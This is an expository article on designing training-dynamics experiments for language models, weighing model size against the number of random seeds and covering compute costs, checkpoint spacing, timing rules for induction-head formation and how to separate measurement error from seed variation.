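# Model size versus number of random seeds in training-dynamics experiments

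## Random seeds, checkpoints and the kinds of claim at stake

A training-dynamics experiment follows a neural network while it learns. Most research on the insides of language models takes a trained model and works out how it produces its answers. Researchers in training dynamics want to know when the internal machinery formed, in what order, and whether it would form again if training started over. Answering the last question means training the same model several times, which uses money that could go toward a bigger model. The choice between more training runs and a bigger model depends on what the researcher hopes to claim.

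A network's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), millions or billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the network receives data in batches, and after each batch an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Each adjustment is one step, and one training of one model from start to finish is a run. A language model trains on text, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its task is to predict the next token. During a run, the experimenter saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen steps, and then tests each one for the structure of interest. A structure here is any identifiable mechanism, representation or skill that a model acquires in training. Its formation time is the step or token count at which it appears, according to a stated rule.

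### The induction head

The best-studied structure of this kind is the induction head. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, consist of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it raises the probability of "sat". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about each token into the position after it. The induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. Because this takes two heads in sequence, an ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it.

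Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed this structure through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They showed each checkpoint a random string of tokens twice and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that would come next if the string repeated. In the standard models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Beforehand, the loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) below the loss on the 50th. The gap then widened to about 0.4 nats and stayed there.

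Later work has shown that the dates are much less fixed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) found that the point at which induction heads form moves by orders of magnitude with batch size and context length. But the 2022 study set the pattern for much of the work that followed, which used a series of checkpoints to date the appearance of a named structure. That study trained each model once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

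### What a seed fixes, and why two runs differ

A seed is the starting value for a program's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same numbers each time. In a training run, the seed mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. What else it determines depends on the code. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, an openly released family of language models, and saved 154 checkpoints per run. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

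A seed may not control every source of randomness in a training run. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, used three seeds per group, but the seed did not affect data shuffling, so all three runs went through the examples in the same order. The published standard deviations therefore cover only the effect of initial weights, as the paper warns. Before reusing a between-seed spread (the standard deviation of a measured quantity across runs that differ only in seed), it is worth checking what the seed controlled.

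In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether small initial differences between runs disappear during training when the runs share their architecture, data and settings. They trained a network to some point, made a copy, disturbed the copy slightly, and then trained both on identical batches with every other source of randomness switched off. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the two copies to different solutions. The same disturbance had much less effect later in training.

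If such a small change is enough, either initial weights or data order should be able to produce most of the variation by itself, and the measurements are consistent with this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to rank the two sources or to be sure that they overlap, though neither looks negligible. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the full spread in image quality, and varying only the data order reproduced 51%. The study also retrained one model 24 times with all the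 random draws held fixed. Such runs can still differ because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, but the study attributes the spread mainly to the intended random draws.

Models with different weights can still develop similar structures, however. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". They examined nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia. In every seed, the largest change in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher with only one run could not have known that the timing came from the training setup while the layer depended on the seed.

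### One large run or many small ones

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one run of a 12-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as 29 runs of a 410-million-parameter model on the same text. The large run shows only one training history, though of a fairly capable model. With 29 small runs, researchers can get some idea of what is typical, but the smaller model may lack the structure they want to study.

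Research groups have made opposite choices between model size and number of seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters and say they prioritized seeds and closely spaced checkpoints over size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) went up to 3 billion parameters but used a single run for nearly every configuration, because the 3-billion-parameter part alone took about 1.07 trillion tokens. Only the setting that mattered most to the conclusions got two more seeds. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, since they provide evidence for different claims.

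### Seven kinds of claim

The table lists the kinds of claim that training-dynamics papers commonly make. The examples are invented, and all concern induction heads so that only the form of the claim changes from row to row. "Recipe" means everything the experimenter decides except the seed: architecture, size, data, optimiser settings and the method of drawing initial weights.

| Claim | Example | What it is about |
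|---|---|---|
| This model contains the structure | The last checkpoint of this run has an induction head in layer 5 | One model |
| It typically forms at time T | Induction heads form at about 2 billion tokens | One recipe |
| Its timing varies by so much | Formation time has a standard deviation of 0.2 billion tokens across seeds | One recipe |
| A forms before B | Previous-token heads form before induction heads | One recipe |
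| A changed recipe shifts the timing | Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form in fewer steps | Two recipes |
| A given share of runs acquires it | Nine runs in ten develop an induction head | One recipe |
| Timing changes with model size | Induction heads form earlier in larger models | A series of recipes, one per size |

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had described BERT, an early and very popular language model, but most of that work relied on a handful of downloadable checkpoints. It was unclear which findings were due to BERT's design and which to chance in a single training run, so the team trained 25 new BERT models with different seeds.

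A claim about an artifact needs no second run. Olsson and colleagues report that a head in layer 7 of their 40-layer model copies repeated text and also links words across English, French and German. They can check this on the same model with more text and better tests. Every other row of the table is a claim about what a recipe tends to produce, and one run is only one sample of what it can produce. For those claims, the run is the unit of replication, which is the statistical term for what must be repeated independently for a claim to generalise.

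A single training run is one sample, however much data it yields. It can have 154 checkpoints, hundreds of heads and any number of test sentences, but these only sharpen the description of that run, just as weighing one child every week doesn't show how much growth varies between children. Error bars based on test items alone can also be far too narrow. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task), the variation between repeated trainings was about twice the variation from sampling. The paper argues that anyone who reports that recipe A scored higher than recipe B is assuming that A would score the same if trained again, and that this assumption is untested until someone repeats A.

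Most rows of the table have published examples. For typical timing, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, with striking regularity across seeds, but their position in the network was much less consistent. The paper also usefully adds to the table that a claim has to specify which property of the structure is supposed to recur. Two models might have heads that do the same job, develop at the same time, sit at the same depth, connect to other heads in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

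The work by Aoyama and colleagues illustrates a claim about a changed recipe. They trained small transformers with batch sizes from 4 to 512 and context sizes (the number of tokens the model sees at once) from 4 to 2,048. The number of steps before induction heads form turned out to be proportional to

B^(−0.37) × C^(−0.62)

where B is the batch size and C the context size. Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 23%. It also raises the number of tokens by about 55%, because each step now uses twice as many, so "earlier" and "later" change places with the unit on the axis. Most configurations had one seed, and the team ran two more seeds on six of them, which agreed closely.

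The same two studies show how much a claim about size depends on the structure in question. Trott found that previous-token heads appear earlier in larger Pythia models. In their regression, Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form. The studies looked at different heads and used different rules for deciding when a head has formed, so both results may well be right.

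Estimating the share of runs that produce a result takes more runs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of a small transformer on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The copies differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses fell within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each copy on a new task. Each fine-tuning problem used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test problems mixed the two. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 15 of the 278 runs, or 5.4%, reached 0.30. Someone who trained only one copy would most likely have seen accuracy below 0.30 and concluded that the recipe doesn't produce this ability at all.

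### Deciding what counts as noise

The decision to train many seeds and average over them is partly a decision about what the research is for, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Any theory must explain some things and set others aside. A researcher who studies a phenomenon across seeds has declared, usually without saying so, that the details of each seed are "noise to be averaged over, not signal to be accounted for".

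Often that is the right decision. The layer that hosts the disambiguating head in Pythia may well be a matter of chance, and a paper that built a theory on its being layer 3 would then be explaining random variation. Biderman and colleagues criticize statements such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" for the same reason. The neurons that take part in a mechanism vary even where the mechanism is stable, so a description of single neurons records an implementation detail.

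In other cases the differences between seeds are the finding. Yang and Park investigated what set the few good runs apart among their 278, where an average would have shown a recipe that generalises poorly. They found that copying a good run's internal representation of the cities into two poor runs raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, whereas copying the good run's outputs had no effect. Likewise, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained 12 seeds of a three-layer transformer to see which of three competing induction circuits wins in each. Someone studying only whether the model can continue a pattern could treat which circuit wins as noise.

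Biderman and colleagues give an example in which researchers regularly confuse the two objects of study, the training recipe and the individual model. To find which training examples caused a behaviour, some methods estimate what would happen on average if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained. Others estimate how each example affected the model produced by one actual run. The answers can differ because data seen late in training have more influence on the final model, but neither is wrong. Checking the first kind of answer takes many runs because it describes the recipe. Averaging over seeds doesn't suit the second kind, since it would remove the individual model being studied.

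## What each run costs and how many seeds one large model buys

The compute for a training run depends mainly on two numbers, the model's parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

C is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives this estimate, and researchers still use it to calculate how much compute a run needs. Every seed has the same N and D, so ten seeds take ten times as much compute as one.

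The number of small runs that take the same compute as one large run depends on how the number of training tokens, D, changes with model size. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, compute grows in proportion to the parameter count, N, so one run at 6.9 billion parameters (6.9B) takes as much compute as about 17 runs at 410 million (410M). *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) did this, training every model size on about 300 billion tokens.

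The alternative is to train larger models on more text. The Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022) implies that a fixed compute budget yields the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N². Compute then rises with the square of model size, so one 6.9B run uses as much compute as about 283 runs at 410M.

The second ratio is mostly the wrong one for studying formation times, because the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given budget, which has little to do with when structures form. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that induction heads and several other mechanisms appear in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 70M model would stop at 1.4 billion tokens, before any of them had formed, while a 6.9B model would continue to 138 billion. Anyone who wants to watch the same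 structure form at several sizes needs about the same D for all of them, so the realistic ratio is 17 to 1.

PolyPythias added nine seeds to the original at each of five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of ten per size, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The five sizes add up to 685 million parameters, so the 45 new runs took 6 × 9 × 685 million × 300 billion, or about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The nine new runs at 410M used about 60% of that compute. A single Pythia 6.9B run takes slightly more than all 45, at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

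A lab with enough compute can train large models with many seeds. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models on 210 billion tokens each. By the formula, that took about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, eight times the whole PolyPythias addition. They were studying how much benchmark scores vary between seeds, and the 21 checkpoints they kept per run, one every 10 billion tokens, are enough for that. But induction heads would normally have formed before the first checkpoint, and more seeds wouldn't help show when.

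### Checking the formula against GPU-hours

Labs pay for time on GPUs (the chips that do the training), and that time doesn't follow the formula exactly. Biderman and colleagues list how many A100-hours (hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU) each Pythia size required. The 6.9B model took 33,500 and the 410M model took 2,540, so one large run cost about as much as 13 small ones, where the formula gives 17. The 70M model took 510, so the large run cost about as much as 66 of those, where the formula gives 99.

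Dividing the formula's FLOP by the reported hours gives the speed of each chip, which is about 103 trillion operations per second for the 6.9B model, 81 trillion for the 410M model and 69 trillion for the 70M model. GPUs are most efficient when multiplying large matrices. A small model has narrow ones, so the chip spends more of its time fetching data and starting new operations. But the 12B model was slower than the 6.9B model, at 83 trillion, probably because the team had to split it across four GPUs, which had to keep exchanging intermediate results.

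The formula also doesn't specify which parameters to include in N. A language model has a table that stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Pythia models have a second table of the same size that turns the network's final state into a prediction. Because the vocabulary barely changes with model size, the two tables make up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models, with 73% in the 70M model and well under a tenth in the 6.9B model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left embeddings out of N, while the Chinchilla study included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

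Neither convention is quite right for estimating a small model's compute. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the output table requires a full matrix multiplication. If N excludes both tables, the formula counts only 19 million of the 70M model's parameters and misses more than half of the matrix work, which is one reason small models take more compute than predicted. If N includes both, the formula counts lookups as if they were matrix multiplications. Either way, it ignores the arithmetic of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds about a third to the 70M model's non-embedding compute and 4% to the 6.9B model's. With these corrections, the 70M model's compute is about what the formula gives for 51 million parameters. Its chips therefore performed about 50 trillion useful operations per second, half the rate of the 6.9B run.

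This reverses the PolyPythias comparison. At the reported rates, the 27 new runs at 70M, 160M and 410M alone would take about 36,700 A100-hours, more than one 6.9B run. The formula is good enough for a first plan, but researchers should time a few hundred steps at each size on the hardware they will use before choosing the number of seeds.

Biderman and colleagues considered training many seeds but rejected it as "ruinously expensive", estimating that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. Nearly all of that would have gone on the big models. Training one model of each of the eight sizes took 136,070 A100-hours, and the three smallest used only 4,080 of them, or 3%. If the $10 million was for all eight sizes, 25 seeds of the three smallest would have cost about $300,000.

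### Stopping early

Studying a structure that forms within 5 billion tokens doesn't require a run of 300 billion. Stopping at 10 billion leaves a margin and cuts the compute thirtyfold. A 6.9B run then takes about 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a 410M run on all 300 billion tokens (7.4 × 10^20).

The table shows what a budget of 10^21 FLOP allows at 10 billion tokens per run. The last two columns repeat the calculation in GPU time, using the hours Biderman and colleagues reported and a budget of 2,700 A100-hours, the time 10^21 FLOP would take at the 6.9B model's speed.

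| Model size | FLOP per run | Runs for 10^21 FLOP | A100-hours per run | Runs for 2,700 A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4.2 × 10^18 | 238 | 17 | 158 |
| 160M | 9.6 × 10^18 | 104 | 34 | 78 |
| 410M | 2.5 × 10^19 | 40 | 85 | 31 |
| 1.4B | 8.4 × 10^19 | 11 | 237 | 11 |
| 6.9B | 4.1 × 10^20 | 2 | 1,117 | 2 |

A budget of 10^21 FLOP is modest in money terms, at about $2,300 to $3,000 on rented H100s, or more for the smallest models. This assumes that an H100, the A100's successor, runs at a third of its rated speed, which is about what the A100s achieved on Pythia 6.9B, and so takes some 840 hours. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Such estimates date quickly, and later in the autumn rental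 rates were falling and sellers had servers they couldn't sell, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

Stopping early complicates the choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Pythia's training code raises the learning rate over roughly the first 2,000 steps, then lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. A researcher who wants only 5,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens) can either cut this schedule off or compress it.

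A run stopped at step 5,000 reproduces the first 5,000 steps of the full run, so the formation times are the same in both. But the learning rate at that point is still at 99.9% of its peak. Models usually improve a good deal as the rate comes down, so the last checkpoint will be worse than that of a model whose schedule ended there. Its final loss and benchmark scores are therefore not comparable with those of a finished model.

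Compressing the learning-rate schedule lets a shorter run complete it, but changes the training recipe. If everything shrinks in proportion, warmup ends at step 70 instead of step 2,000. In Pythia, induction heads form at around step 1,000, while the learning rate is still rising, so compression could easily change when they form. For studying formation times, it is safer to keep the original schedule and stop the run early.

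A constant learning rate reduces the number of runs needed, because one long run also supplies the result for every shorter length, whereas a cosine schedule needs a separate run for each length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that switching to a constant rate saved roughly as much compute as the study used to search for good training settings.

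A short run also misses effects that appear later in training. After step 65,000, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on problems whose terms had been common in the training data. On multiplication problems with four worked examples in the prompt, the 2.8B model's accuracy gap linked to term frequency grew from 12.6 points at step 13,000 to 66 at the end of training. In the 160M model, the gap never exceeded 11.2 points. Neither a short run of the large model nor any number of full runs at 160M would have revealed the effect.

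Stopping early also makes it harder to tell whether a run was normal. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to reliably predict a run's final performance from statistics of its weights. A run stopped at step 5,000 might have gone badly wrong later, though that matters little if the claim is only about something that formed at step 1,000.

The figure of 10 billion tokens is specific to Pythia's settings, because the point at which the structure forms depends heavily on batch size and context length. One pilot run, continued well past the expected point, can set the cutoff with little compute. The cutoff also needs some margin, since a run without the structure at the last checkpoint might have acquired it a little later.

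### Storage, analysis and attention

Some resource needs besides training compute grow with the number of runs, but many small runs can take up less storage than one large run. With tokens and checkpoints per run held fixed, storage rises with the parameter count N, just as compute does. At two bytes per parameter, 154 checkpoints fill about 126 gigabytes for a 410M model and 2.1 terabytes for a 6.9B model. The 45 PolyPythias runs have 6,930 checkpoints in total and take up about 1.9 terabytes, a little less than one 6.9B run. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's internal state, and saving it makes each checkpoint several times larger.

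Analysis can take more compute than training. Prediction alone takes about 2N operations per token, so running a million tokens through each of 154 checkpoints adds only 0.5% to the compute for a 10-billion-token training run. But if a researcher repeats the test with each of the 410M model's 384 attention heads switched off in turn, to find out which ones matter, the analysis takes about twice as much compute as the training. Van der Wal and colleagues saved compute by running their benchmarks on only 27 of each run's 154 checkpoints. These included steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 but nothing in between, which suits a study of overall progress but would be far too coarse to determine when an induction head forms. Madaan and colleagues, who had 210 checkpoints, found that bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test questions) took a lot of compute, and they also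 used a simple formula for the error bars.

More runs also take more of the researcher's time. One person can look through the heads of two large models by hand and notice something unexpected. With 238 models, they need an automatic rule to decide when the structure has formed, plus time to check the runs where the result looks odd. Some runs will also need a closer look for other reasons, such as the sudden loss spikes in two of the ten PolyPythias seeds at 410M.

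An error in a shared recipe affects every seed, so it makes sense to train one run and take it through the entire analysis before launching the other 39. Biderman and colleagues trained the whole Pythia suite twice because the first version had small inconsistencies in batch size and learning-rate schedule between model sizes. They also used two versions of the dataset, which brought the total to 544,280 A100-hours, four times the compute for a single set of models.

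## Measuring when a structure forms

Estimating when a structure forms from a run's checkpoints requires a score for how far the structure has developed at each checkpoint and a rule for picking one point on the resulting curve. The choice of score, the choice of rule and the checkpoint spacing can each change the estimate considerably.

### The prefix-matching score

The usual score for induction heads is the prefix-matching score, which comes from the repeated-string test that Olsson and colleagues introduced. The string has L random tokens, which keep the model from relying on phrases it has memorised, and Aoyama and colleagues use L = 50 where the context is long enough. The score is the head's average attention, over the second copy, to the token that came next in the first:

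PS = (1/L) × Σ α(i, i − L + 1), summed over i from L + 1 to 2L

Here α(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to position j when it processes position i. If the string begins 7, 2, 9, a perfect induction head at the second 7 puts all its attention on the first 2. A perfect head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens scores about 0.014 when L is 50.

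Chance scores are much higher in models with very short contexts. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and concluded that a head must score at least 0.72 to beat chance with a context of 4 tokens, and at least 0.16 with a context of 16. A threshold of 0.5 would be fine for Pythia, but in a model with a 4-token context, heads could pass it by chance and be mistaken for induction heads.

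Each head has its own curve, and researchers usually take the highest score across heads at each checkpoint. Tracing back only the heads that do the job in the finished model can give a later date, because other heads may have done it first. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters. Of all the heads that were among the first to pass the induction test or that passed it at the end, only about a third were in both groups.

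The score also leaves out half of the original definition, which is that the head must raise the probability of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attended to the right token but lowered its probability.

### Three rules on one curve

Suppose the best head in a run has these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
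|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The three common timing rules, with two variants, give dates from 930 to 1,400:

| Rule | Formation time |
|---|---|
| First checkpoint above 0.5 | 1,400 |
| First checkpoint above 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Steepest slope (middle of the gap) | 1,300 |
| Sharpest upward bend | 1,000 |
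| First knot of a three-segment fit | about 930 |

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the first crossing of a threshold because they wanted a rule less sensitive to small fluctuations than one based on slope. The rule is simple and can be used to report that a structure never formed. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a noisy score may cross it once and fall back. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which looks for the layer at which information becomes available, cites work showing that the first crossing is a biased estimate of an onset. A common precaution is to require the score to stay above the threshold, as *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) did for ten consecutive evaluations in one experiment.

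A fixed threshold also fails to distinguish a late start from a slow rise. In the invented run, halving the slope without moving the start would delay the crossing of 0.5 by about 400 steps. This matters when comparing training recipes, since Aoyama and colleagues found that shorter contexts make the rise later and slower.

Slope rules need no threshold. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, are sometimes cited for the steepest slope, but their formula finds the sharpest upward bend, which comes earlier. For a score f and a chosen interval Δ, it picks the step t that maximises

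[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reused this formula for the loss on individual examples. The result depends on Δ, and there is always a maximum, even on a curve with no abrupt change. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty that suppressed the attention structure they were studying, the runs showed no clear onset, but a slope rule applied without checking the curves would still have given an onset time.

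Aoyama and colleagues use a piecewise linear fit, with three connected straight lines for the curve's flat start, rise and plateau. The formation time is the first knot, where the first two lines meet. The fit uses every checkpoint, can place the knot between two of them, and gives the slope separately. Like a slope rule, it gives a formation time even if nothing formed, so it needs a separate check that the final score is above chance. With that check, it's the best of the three methods for comparing recipes if several checkpoints fall within the rise.

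### The date also depends on the score

Aoyama and colleagues also measured recall accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction is the token that would continue the repeated string. Recall accuracy rises slightly later than the prefix-matching score. The correct token can move from last place among 50,257 candidates to second place without changing the accuracy. The choice of score also changes the apparent effect of the training recipe. The 23% cut in steps from doubling the batch size becomes 34% when measured by recall accuracy instead of the prefix-matching score.

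Chen and colleagues found a similar order in BERT. Attention heads that link grammatically related words appeared abruptly, and the model's accuracy on a grammar test rose sharply only afterwards. A claim that "syntax forms at step T" could refer to either event.

Xu's measurements differ much more. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the outputs of one future induction head had spread over many more dimensions by 0.54 billion tokens, but the head first passed the induction test at 6.3 billion, nearly twelve times as many tokens. The test required a head to attend to the correct token 50 times as much as to others. Some of the delay comes from the choice of checkpoints, because Xu's main analysis had none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check of noise levels at 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head in that model already attended to the correct token 125 times as much as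 to others.

### Checkpoint spacing limits the resolution

A checkpoint series shows only that the structure formed somewhere between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. If formation is equally likely anywhere in a gap of width d, reporting the midpoint gives an error with a standard deviation of

d / √12 ≈ 0.29d

Threshold rules usually report the later checkpoint, which also makes the date late by d/2 on average. A fitted knot can be more accurate, but only if several checkpoints fall within the rise.

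Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. A gap of 1,000 steps adds an error of about 289 steps, or 0.6 billion tokens, to the estimate of when a structure forms. That error hardly matters at step 100,000, but induction heads form at around step 1,000, and the next checkpoint is at step 2,000. Several other mechanisms also appear from step 1,000 to step 5,000, a range with only five of the 154 checkpoints.

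In many other model families, the first trained checkpoint comes too late to show when a structure forms. Aoyama and colleagues passed over OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its first trained checkpoint comes at about 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably formed. Xu's results cast a little doubt on that timing, since three heads in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo with a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens passed the strict test only at 23 billion. The problem seems to persist in newer releases, since the OLMo 3 checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) jump from step 0 to step 1,000.

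Coarse checkpoint spacing can also make two events look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps but had only about 15 snapshots of each large one, with the step number doubling each time. They warn that at that resolution, two changes coinciding is weaker evidence of a connection. In Pythia, induction heads and heads that attend to the first token appear together at about 6 billion tokens, which Xu likewise attributes to the limited resolution of the checkpoints.

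Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely variation across seeds can be measured. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases. For the 160-million-parameter model, they report the first phase change at step 2,000 with a standard deviation of zero. Their checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so this shows only that every run changed within the same gap between checkpoints. Even if the true standard deviation were 250 steps, ten runs would all change within one gap 63% of the time, assuming a normal distribution centred on the gap. Rivière and Trott found regular timing in nine Pythia seeds, but this result has the same limitation, since "between steps 1,000 and 2,000" is a single gap.

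Some experiments have used better checkpoint schedules. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used the Mistral replications of GPT-2, which include five runs at each of two sizes, with checkpoints every 50 steps up to step 2,000 and every 100 up to 20,000. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) saved 222 checkpoints per run over a million steps, with the gaps widening steadily from 100 steps to 25,000. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart to follow induction heads, so it retrained the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps.

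Computing the score during training without saving the weights uses even fewer resources. Scoring a hundred test strings of 100 tokens each adds less than 0.2% to the compute of one Pythia training step. But nobody can try a different score afterwards without saved weights, so it makes sense to save some checkpoints too.

### Working on a log scale

Formation times are best compared on a log scale, which measures delays as ratios. Aoyama and Wilcox found transitions at anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, and a delay of 50 million tokens would be large at the low end of that range and negligible at the high end. With logs, the spread is also the same whether time is measured in steps or tokens. Within one training recipe, converting steps to tokens multiplies every formation time by the same number, which shifts all the logs equally and doesn't change their standard deviation.

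Base-2 logarithms of the training step are convenient because they measure time in doublings. If each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the last, the gap between checkpoints is always one doubling, which adds an error of 0.29 doublings to the measured formation time.

### Runs in which the structure never forms

If a run reaches its last checkpoint without forming the structure, its formation time is right-censored, meaning it is known only to be later than the end of the run. Dropping these runs removes the slowest ones, so the recipe looks faster than it is. Suppose ten runs would form a structure at 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 steps, but training stops at 8,000. The eight observed times average 4,500 steps, while the true average is 5,500. The median of all ten can still be calculated as 5,500, because this only requires knowing that the two censored times are later than the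 rest.

*Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) records when a score first reaches 0.90 in each run. It reports the share of runs that never reach 0.90, but its mean time covers only the runs that do. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, uses all the runs. Let F(t) be the probability that the structure has formed by time t. A run in which it formed between checkpoints a and b contributes F(b) − F(a) to the likelihood. A run in which it had not formed by the last checkpoint contributes 1 − F(last checkpoint). A run in which it was already present at the first checkpoint contributes F(first checkpoint). Xu's mixture-of-experts model is an example of this last case, since it had at least five induction heads at its first public checkpoint, 20 billion tokens into training.

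These formulas can't distinguish a run that would form the structure late from one that never would. Training well past the expected time can sometimes settle which it is. Aoyama and colleagues saw no induction heads with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens and left those models out of their timing law. At a context of 16, the law would have predicted formation after about 10 million tokens, but training continued to 1 billion, so those runs weren't just slow. The law applies only to recipes in which induction heads form.

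### Separating measurement error from seed variation

The spread that a researcher observes between seeds has two sources, and if they are independent their variances add:

observed variance = seed variance + measurement variance

Measurement variance includes d²/12 from checkpoint spacing, plus any noise from the test strings and the fit. For any timing rule, a researcher can estimate the spacing part from one densely scored run. They keep every tenth score, apply the rule, repeat this from each of the ten possible starting points and measure how much the resulting times differ. This is worth doing before interpreting small spreads. For instance, Aoyama and colleagues report spreads across three seeds that are mostly no larger than d/√12 for their checkpoints, though their fitted knots should be somewhat more precise than that.

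The sum works when the true spread between seeds is at least about half the gap between checkpoints. At exactly half a gap, checkpoint spacing accounts for a quarter of the observed variance, and removing that quarter improves the average as much as going from nine runs to twelve. With a smaller true spread, most runs fall into the same gap and share the same error, so averaging over more seeds doesn't remove it.

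In an invented example, ten runs have checkpoints at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The structure forms in the first gap between checkpoints in two runs, in the second gap in six and in the third gap in two. On a log scale, the midpoint of the second gap is step 1,414, and the other two midpoints are one doubling away on either side. The observed variance is therefore (2 + 2)/9 = 0.444.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation (doublings) |
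|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.444 | 0.67 |
| Checkpoint spacing | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Seeds | 0.361 | 0.60 |

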